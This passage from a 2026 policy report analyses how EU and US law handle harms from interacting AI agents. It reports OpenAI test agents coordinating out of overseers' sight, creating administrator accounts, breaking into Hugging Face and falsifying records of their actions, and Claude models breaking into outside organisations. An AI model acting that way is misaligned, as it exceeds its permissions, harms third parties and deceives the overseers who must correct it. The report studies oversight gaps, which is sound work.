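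Hugging Face, by contrast, could see what the intruder was doing on its servers and recognised it as an AI agent, but could not see the test the agent was trying to pass or the hundreds of other agents helping it. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity before the two companies' teams made contact.

The two companies identified the source by combining their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Neither company was required to keep such records in a form the other could use, so the match depended partly on luck and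 much more on both companies' willingness to talk.

The DseWiki moderator, and later the researchers, could read all of the agents' messages but could not see who had launched the agents or why. The Swarmchasers volunteers still have this problem with most of the sites they have found. With an *agent identifier*, a verifiable label that ties actions to a particular agent and a responsible party, the moderator would have known on 2 June whom to contact.

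Only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it acted fast once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Five days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. Hugging Face could only defend its own servers. DseWiki's operator could close the site to anonymous editing, but did so only in early September, two months after the agents had left.

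### Officials and the company's account

Public authorities could not observe either incident themselves. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki, but would not say when. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

After the attack on Hugging Face, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says that the company refused to answer, and he has promised hearings if his party wins the House in November. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also publicly called on OpenAI on 25 July to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had already promised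 a technical report, which it published on 26 August.

The outside review by Wijk and colleagues is the closest to an independent account, but OpenAI set its limits. OpenAI chose the period to review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

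David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

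A third case suggests that notice can also come late when only one agent is involved. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The difficulty of seeing what agents do to each other cannot explain this delay. An Australian inquiry is under way, and the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is conducting its own probe.

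## The EU AI Act: duties and powers attached to single models and systems

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information from OpenAI about the 2026 incidents. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and it covers companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU. Several of its articles mention interaction between AI systems, but each duty falls on one company for its own model or system, and regulators' powers also apply to single models or systems.

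The EU AI Act sets different rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build on them. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many tasks, and most AI agents run on one. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of these models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model therefore counts as two regulated objects, the model and the agent, whose providers may have different duties. If one company provides both, the AI Office supervises both, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

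### Which agents the Act covers

Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing definitions cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), researchers at the nonprofit The Future Society, agree that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice.

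One reason is that the Act covers many agents but attaches few duties to them. Its heaviest duties for systems apply only to *high-risk* ones. Under Article 6, these are safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and systems with a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring staff or dispatching ambulances. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk, but say sales and coding agents mostly face transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

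The Act would have imposed no duties on the fly book's two sellers. One of its recitals excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and setting the price of a book is not a high-risk purpose anyway.

Maartje Nugteren warns in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that agents outside the high-risk category may together create risks that no provider has to assess. Nugteren wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft.

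In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would close one loophole. Suppose a company splits its hiring software into three agents, one to read CVs, one to score them and one to draw up the shortlist. According to Nugteren, the draft confirms that linked modules that together influence a high-risk decision count as a single AI system, so the company could not escape the rules by arguing that no module makes the decision alone. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 June. The guidelines would not help with agents that belong to different companies and share no high-risk purpose.

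The Act places its heaviest model duties on models with *systemic risk*, which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In finance, the term refers to a risk to the whole system. Article 3(65) defines it more narrowly, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models that has a large effect on the EU market and the potential to spread widely. This definition covers some interaction risks, such as a swarm of agents hacking other companies, but not a price spiral between two sellers, because that needs no advanced capability.

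### Tests for a partner nobody has met

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks and test the system (Article 9). The Act also refers to other AI systems at this stage. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with them. Article 15 requires resilience to errors from interaction with other systems, and the technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside software.

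A provider therefore can't ignore other companies' agents, but Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. Nugteren writes that providers cannot test against every possible partner, yet as agents from different companies meet more often, it becomes harder to claim that the resulting risks were unforeseeable. Technical standards might settle how much testing is enough, but the European standards bodies were still drafting them in early 2026.

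Article 55 similarly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from its development, sale or use. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt to show what an evaluation of one model can miss. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent when each worked alone. The experiment tested what an attacker could do by dividing a harmful task between two models, so it is evidence about misuse more than about unplanned interactions.

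### What the Code of Practice leaves open

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds some detail on the duties of model providers. Providers can sign and follow it to show that they are meeting those duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Signatories must consider many possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's tendency to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with other AI models or systems. They must also consider the conditions in which the model works, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI.

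Measure 5.1 of the Code also mentions remedies, namely techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. The Code lists these as examples, and a signatory may choose other safeguards if they are appropriate to the risk, although Nugteren describes the techniques as required.

The Code gives providers little instruction on how to test for collusion. It does not specify how many agents to run together, for how long, whether to include a competitor's model, or how much collusion is too much. A provider could arguably satisfy the Code by pairing its model with a scripted partner and counting how often the model agrees to a dishonest proposal. That test would have missed the Claude teams' failure on the sepsis task, because no agent in those teams proposed anything dishonest.

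Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary miscoordination between agents is not among them, so a signatory needs to study it in depth only if its own analysis identifies it as a systemic risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that arise only between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

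### Two ambulance services

To see how the duties fit together, suppose that in 2028 two neighbouring ambulance services use AI agents to dispatch their vehicles. A company called Alder provides the city's agent, and Birch provides the county's. Alder's agent runs on a model from a third company, Cedar. The Act classes Cedar's model as one with systemic risk and both agents as high-risk systems. Both agents have passed every check.

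Each agent must keep one ambulance free for life-threatening calls. It may ask the neighbouring service for cover and count a promised ambulance as its reserve. One busy evening, each service is down to its last free ambulance. The agents ask each other for cover, both agree, and each then sends its last ambulance to a minor injury. Both systems now show one ambulance in reserve, but neither service has one free. A man in the city has a cardiac arrest and dies waiting for an ambulance.

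Alder and Birch had each tested their agent against a simulated neighbour that always had a spare ambulance, and the agent did well. The failure would have shown up if the simulated neighbour had been short of ambulances too. An authority might therefore decide afterwards that the risk was foreseeable and that the companies had broken Article 9 after all. Cedar had tested its model for a general tendency to miscoordinate, but did not know that anyone would use it to dispatch ambulances.

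Both agents keep automatic logs, as Article 12 requires, and the companies or ambulance services that hold the logs must store them for at least six months. Alder's log records the county's promise, the city's promise in return and the departure of the city's last ambulance. Only Birch's log records that the county's agent was relying on the city's ambulance when it sent out the county's own. Each log is adequate for reviewing one agent, but an interaction log would need both.

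Article 72(2) is the closest the Act comes to requiring a check on the combination. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, and where relevant this must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Alder might notice in its own data that promised ambulances often fail to arrive. It would need data from Birch to find out why, but Nugteren points out that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share such findings.

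### Who reports the death

The death is a *serious incident*, which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table below. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines, and reports go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. For models with systemic risk, reports go to the AI Office. The Act requires these reports only "without undue delay", but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, lists deadlines for them.

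| Harm | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not a separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits. Alder must report as soon as it or the city's ambulance service suspects that the agent caused the death, and no later than ten days after either learns of the incident. The ambulance service, as deployer, must also tell Alder and the authority. Cedar must report to the AI Office only if it learns that its model was involved.

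Birch may never report anything, because nobody died in the county and Birch's agent worked as designed. Even if Birch's staff read about the death in a newspaper, they would have no reason to report it unless they suspected that their agent had contributed.

| Company | What it tested | What it recorded | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | The city's agent with a simulated neighbour | The city's half of the exchange | The national authority |
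| Birch | The county's agent with a simulated neighbour | The county's half of the exchange | Nobody, unless it suspects its own agent |
| Cedar | Its model's general tendencies | Whatever it keeps about customers' use | The AI Office, if it learns of its model's role |

No one receives the full sequence of events. A near miss is not a serious incident, so no one receives a count of the other evenings when both reserves were empty but nobody needed an ambulance.

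Nugteren concludes that no single authority gets a complete picture of such an incident. That is true of what authorities receive automatically, but they could obtain more if they thought to ask. Under Article 73(11), national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission would hear about the death through Alder's report as well as Cedar's. A national investigator who read Alder's log would see the county's promise and could then demand the missing half of the record, Birch's log, under Article 21, provided Birch had not yet deleted it.

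Birch could also change its agent in the meantime. Under Article 73(6), a provider investigating an incident it has reported must inform the authorities before altering its system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. That rule would protect the evidence at Alder but would not apply to Birch, which had reported nothing.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for giving users, researchers and civil society no structured way to report incidents. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but only about a suspected breach of the Act. A paramedic who noticed that promised ambulances kept disappearing might have no breach to report.

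### A duty that has barely begun

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

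Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system and one event behind each incident. The law firm Hunton reports that a malfunction under the draft may include "unexpected behaviors", which could cover an agent that acts strangely only when it interacts with another. That phrase would be harder to apply to Alder and Birch, whose agents both followed their rules. Fernández Ashman and colleagues go too far in calling the guidance legally binding, because it only explains how the Commission reads Article 73. The Act itself is binding, and it already covers harm that a system causes "indirectly", so a provider could report its part in an interaction without any change to the law.

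The larger obstacle is that, on one reading of the Act, nobody has to file an Article 73 report before December 2027. Article 73 still has its original start date of 2 August 2026, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU passed the Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

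The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. If the incident involving the two ambulance services happened in December 2026, Alder and Birch would not have to report it under Article 73. Only Cedar might have to report it, although it would know the least about what happened.

The delay gives the Commission time to cover interactions between AI systems in its guidance. Nugteren sees it as extra time to get the rules right. For instance, the guidance could tell Alder to name every outside agent involved in an incident. But guidance can only interpret existing duties, so it could not make Birch report an incident when Birch has no reason to suspect its own agent.

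### Orders to one provider at a time

Once an authority knows about a harmful interaction, it needs a power that fits. The table sets out the main ones.

| Power | What it applies to | When an authority can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A general-purpose model | To check whether its provider complies |
| Evaluate (Article 92) | A general-purpose model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
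| Request safeguards, restriction or withdrawal (Article 93) | A general-purpose model | Where necessary; safeguards against systemic risk require serious, substantiated concern |
| Order corrective action (Article 79) | An AI system that presents a risk | If it breaks the Act's rules |
| Order corrective action (Article 82) | A high-risk system that presents a risk | Even if it complies with the Act |

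The AI Office holds the powers over models. It can also act on an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts the Commission appointed in June 2026. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert has to identify the provider of the model concerned, so if the panel were worried about a combination of models, it would have to send an alert about one of them, or several alerts.

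Article 92 gives more scope for examining how models interact, because it lets the AI Office obtain access to a model and appoint outside experts to test it. Nothing in the article clearly prevents the experts from running two companies' models together if the Office has access to both, which no provider can do alone. But the Office would need grounds to investigate each model, and it could look for systemic risks but not for every kind of harm. Empty ambulance reserves in one county would almost certainly not count as a systemic risk.

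Article 82 fits the ambulance case best, because the national authority does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. The authority could order Alder to stop counting promised ambulances as its reserve. As with the booksellers, that one change would be enough, because the city would then always keep a real ambulance even if Birch changed nothing.

Alder and Birch could each object that their own agent is safe with any neighbour that keeps its promises. Whether the authority could overrule them depends on what it means for a single system to "present a risk". EU product law judges a product's risk under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. If an ambulance dispatcher will normally deal with neighbouring dispatchers, a dangerous response to them is arguably a risk of the product itself. The authority could then issue an order to each company. But Article 82 covers only high-risk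 systems, so if two sales agents were harming customers, the authority would have to rely on Article 79 and find a breach.

These orders would also be slow. If someone dies and the provider takes the full ten days to report it, the authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. The agents could repeat the mistake during those 17 days, or for longer if the authority has to collect the second company's log to understand what happened.

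A deployer could act sooner by switching off its own agent. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent acting in the real world may have no clearly defined safe state and may already have taken irreversible actions. Stopping the city's dispatcher would help only if human dispatchers were ready to take over, and it would not recall an ambulance already sent to a sprained ankle. No article gives an authority the power to suspend contact between two systems while leaving both in use.

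### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Real incidents in 2026 have tested the rules on models. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told the Commission about the attack on Hugging Face before announcing it. They said Anthropic had also given advance notice of three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations during security tests.

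OpenAI went public a day after tracing the attack to its agents, so the Commission must have heard within about a day of the discovery, well inside the five days allowed for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But the five days start only when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the deadline doesn't make providers look for that involvement. By the time OpenAI traced the attack, its agents had been in contact with each other for more than two months.

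The agents' use of DseWiki probably did not trigger the duty. Thousands of unwanted edits to a little-used website are unlikely to count as serious harm to property, and OpenAI disputes that they were a hacking attempt. The internal message boards that preceded the July attack had harmed nobody outside the company. The list of serious incidents does not include unauthorised contact between agents, even when that contact is the best early warning of a serious incident.

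The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August, according to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that about ten companies received the safety questions, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The copyright questions went to about 20 companies according to TVN24 and more than 30 according to Mondaq.

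Questions about the incidents themselves followed in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

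Those questions should reveal cases that the companies have not made public. But the Commission describes them as questions about models escaping their test environments, so the answers might not include an agent that exchanged messages with hundreds of others without leaving its environment.

It is also unclear how much force the requests have. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Commission has not disclosed whether it made simple requests or issued formal decisions. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to supply information or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

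### Models still under test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a stronger defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to attack anyone. Several lawyers therefore think the Act does not reach these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

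According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official offered a compromise reading of the rules. The Commission will not apply them during testing, but they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. Under this reading, the Commission could respond to an escape but could not intervene during the weeks of unsupervised contact that may come before one. In OpenAI's case, intervention would have done the most good during those weeks.

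Another argument relies on Article 55. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if it began only at release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's thinking who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this reading, the Commission could examine how a company supervises its agents before any of them escape. The argument looks strongest for models already on sale when the tests took place, because the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before a model reaches the market. It is weaker for a model that no customer has used. No court has ruled on either reading.

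The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

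## US state laws on frontier models, and damages claims when several agents cause harm

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act. The nearest substitutes are laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report certain incidents to the state. These laws don't compensate anyone for a loss, so an injured person or company has to sue, mostly under much older rules on contracts, negligence and defective products.

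### Three laws with nearly the same wording

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) count it as the third such state law.

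The California, revised New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Assembly, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

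Companies that only build agents on someone else's model, or only use those agents, have no duties under these laws. In the ambulance example, Alder and Birch would have no duties, but Cedar would have some if its model passed the higher threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
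| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
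| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and can sue only large developers for them. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses don't mention them.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety plans and public reports. The audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the auditor does not have to test any models, let alone two companies' models together.

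In September 2026, six technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal duty.

### "A single incident involving a frontier model"

All three laws aim to prevent *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" that does one of the following:

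- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the state, but not every such risk. The term covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

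The phrase "a frontier model" does little to exclude harm caused by several agents, because a model need only contribute materially to the harm, and developers must report incidents that involve "one or more" of their models. If a thousand copies of one model brought down a power grid, its developer could hardly object that no single copy did it. If two developers' models brought it down together, both developers would probably have to report the incident.

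The requirement that the damage come from "a single incident" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 20,000 small businesses use purchasing agents, and misunderstandings between agents cost each business $100,000 over a year. The total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold. But each bad order is arguably its own incident, and even one business's losses for the whole year are only one ten-thousandth of the threshold. None of the laws defines "incident", so an attorney general could argue that a common cause, such as a faulty update that reached every agent on the same day, makes the losses one incident. That argument would be much weaker if different pairs of agents had failed in different ways over many months.

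The purchasing agents would fall outside the definition for another reason. An unintentional mistake in an order is not a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime, and an agent that follows its instructions has not obviously evaded anyone's control.

The same problem arises with the ambulances. One death is enough under the loss-of-control category, but both dispatchers did what their operators told them to, so Cedar could reasonably conclude that no loss of control had occurred. All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a paramedic could report the missing ambulances, but they would still have to meet the definition of such an incident.

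SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls this gap a mistake. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. SB 53's deception category comes closest to covering the attack, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. But OpenAI could argue that the falsification did not materially increase the risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company had asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

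### Promises, summaries and lawsuits

The states have more power to enforce a developer's own promises. Each law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If a developer promised to test its agents in groups, the state could enforce that promise, but no state requires developers to make it.

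Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This includes the risk from models that get around oversight, so California might have learned about OpenAI's message boards from a summary before July, but only if OpenAI had recognised the boards as part of a catastrophic risk.

New York's regulator can adopt additional reporting rules, including rules on what developers must report after an incident. It could perhaps use these to make developers name the other companies whose agents were involved.

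None of the three laws lets an official order a developer to pause or withdraw a model, so a state that wants to do this has to rely on other law, which all three leave in place. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that poorly monitored testing created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the suit succeeds, a court could order OpenAI to end the nuisance, which SB 53's penalties can't do. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

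Congress could still override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors proposed in November letting states keep more protective rules. The bill would not affect generally applicable law, so ordinary damages claims would probably survive.

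### Forty meals marked "N"

Suppose a caterer in Los Angeles needs 2,000 meals for a conference, 40 of them without nuts. The caterer's purchasing agent hires a food broker's agent and marks the 40 meals "N", the caterer's usual code for "no nuts". The broker has told its agent to pass on customers' codes unchanged. That agent chooses an ordering tool run by a software company in London, and in that tool "N" means "contains nuts". The supplier sends 40 meals with nuts, labelled "N". A guest with an allergy eats one and spends a week in hospital. The caterer throws out the remaining food and pays $50,000 for replacements.

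All three systems followed their instructions. The caterer and the guest have both suffered a loss, but their legal positions are very different.

The caterer's simplest claim is against the broker, for breach of contract. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. If the broker promised 40 meals without nuts, the caterer needs to prove only what the broker promised and what arrived, not which system misread the code. The broker might reply that it promised only to pass on an "N", or that its standard terms limit what it owes.

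The caterer has no contract with the software company and would have to sue it for negligence. Courts in California and most other states generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, with exceptions for certain special relationships. The caterer might therefore recover nothing from the software company, even with a perfect record of the company's mistake.

This rule does not bar the guest's claim, because the injury was physical. To win a negligence claim, the guest must prove that a company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury.

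A court would readily find that the caterer owed its guests a duty of care. The broker and the software company are further removed, but both handle allergen instructions, and garbling one could foreseeably hurt someone.

A company breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care in writing its software's instructions, connecting the software to other systems or checking the result, even if the software did as instructed. The caterer's staff could have read the ingredients. The broker could have told its agent to spell out allergens. The software company could have made its tool ask for confirmation before accepting a one-letter code for a dangerous ingredient. Each precaution would have taken little effort, so a jury could find all three companies careless.

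Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses this defence when several companies' systems interact. On the wording she quotes, all of them seem to lose it. AB 316 does not divide the blame among them, and each company can still argue that the others are responsible. New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to do so.

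The law allows a harm to have several causes, so causation is less of a problem than one might expect. The guest would have been unharmed if any one of the three companies had taken its precaution, so each company's carelessness was a cause.

### Who pays when three companies are at fault

Suppose the jury assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the caterer, 50 per cent to the broker and 30 per cent to the software company. It sets the guest's damages at $60,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 for pain and suffering.

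Under *joint and several liability*, a claimant can collect the full damages from any one defendant, which can then recover the others' shares from them. This protects the claimant when one defendant is bankrupt or out of reach. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share.

California uses both rules. Each company is liable for the whole $60,000, but only for its own share of the $40,000. If the software company went bankrupt, the guest could still collect the $60,000 from the caterer or the broker. Of the $40,000, the guest could collect $8,000 from the caterer and $20,000 from the broker, but not the software company's $12,000 share.

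In Illinois, a defendant that is less than 25 per cent at fault generally owes only its own share of damages other than medical bills. With three companies in the chain, at least one will usually be above that threshold. But if five companies were equally at fault, each would be at 20 per cent, and none would have to cover another's share of the lost wages or the pain and suffering. The more companies a chain of agents involves, the less joint liability may protect the person harmed.

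### The records the guest would need

| Record | What it could prove | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The caterer's instructions and its agent's message | What the caterer asked for | Caterer, or the provider of its agent |
| The message the broker's agent received, and the request it sent on | Whether the broker's agent changed or explained the code | Broker |
| The tool's input log, and its manual on that date | How the tool read "N" | Software company |
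| Test results and earlier complaints | Whether a company knew of the danger | Each company |
| Contracts and insurance policies | Who agreed to pay for such mistakes | Each company |

The guest starts with none of these. Once a lawsuit begins, US courts let a claimant demand documents from the defendants and from others who hold relevant evidence, though getting them from a company in London can take longer. These demands can't produce logs that were never kept. A company's duty to preserve evidence usually starts only when it has reason to expect a lawsuit. If the broker routinely deletes logs after 30 days and first hears from the guest's lawyer after 60, the record may be gone even though no one broke a rule.

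California courts have sometimes helped claimants who could not prove which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye by a pellet but could not show whose gun it came from. The state's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not fired the shot. The guest could try the same argument if nobody could tell from the logs whether the broker's agent or the London tool had garbled the code. But the man in *Summers* could prove that both hunters had been careless, and he had sued them both.

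### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, would help the guest but not the caterer. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

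Suppose the conference took place in Lisbon. Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, or damage to property or data that the owner uses only for work. The Directive would therefore cover the guest's injury but not the caterer's $50,000, for which the caterer would have to rely on its contract or national law.

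The Directive addresses interaction more directly than the US rules do. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The guest could argue that an ordering tool is defective if it accepts other companies' allergen codes without checking what they mean, even if it worked perfectly with its own. The software company would reply that it could not foresee every code an unfamiliar agent might send. The AI Act leaves the same dispute open in relation to testing, whereas under the Directive a court would settle it after someone had been hurt.

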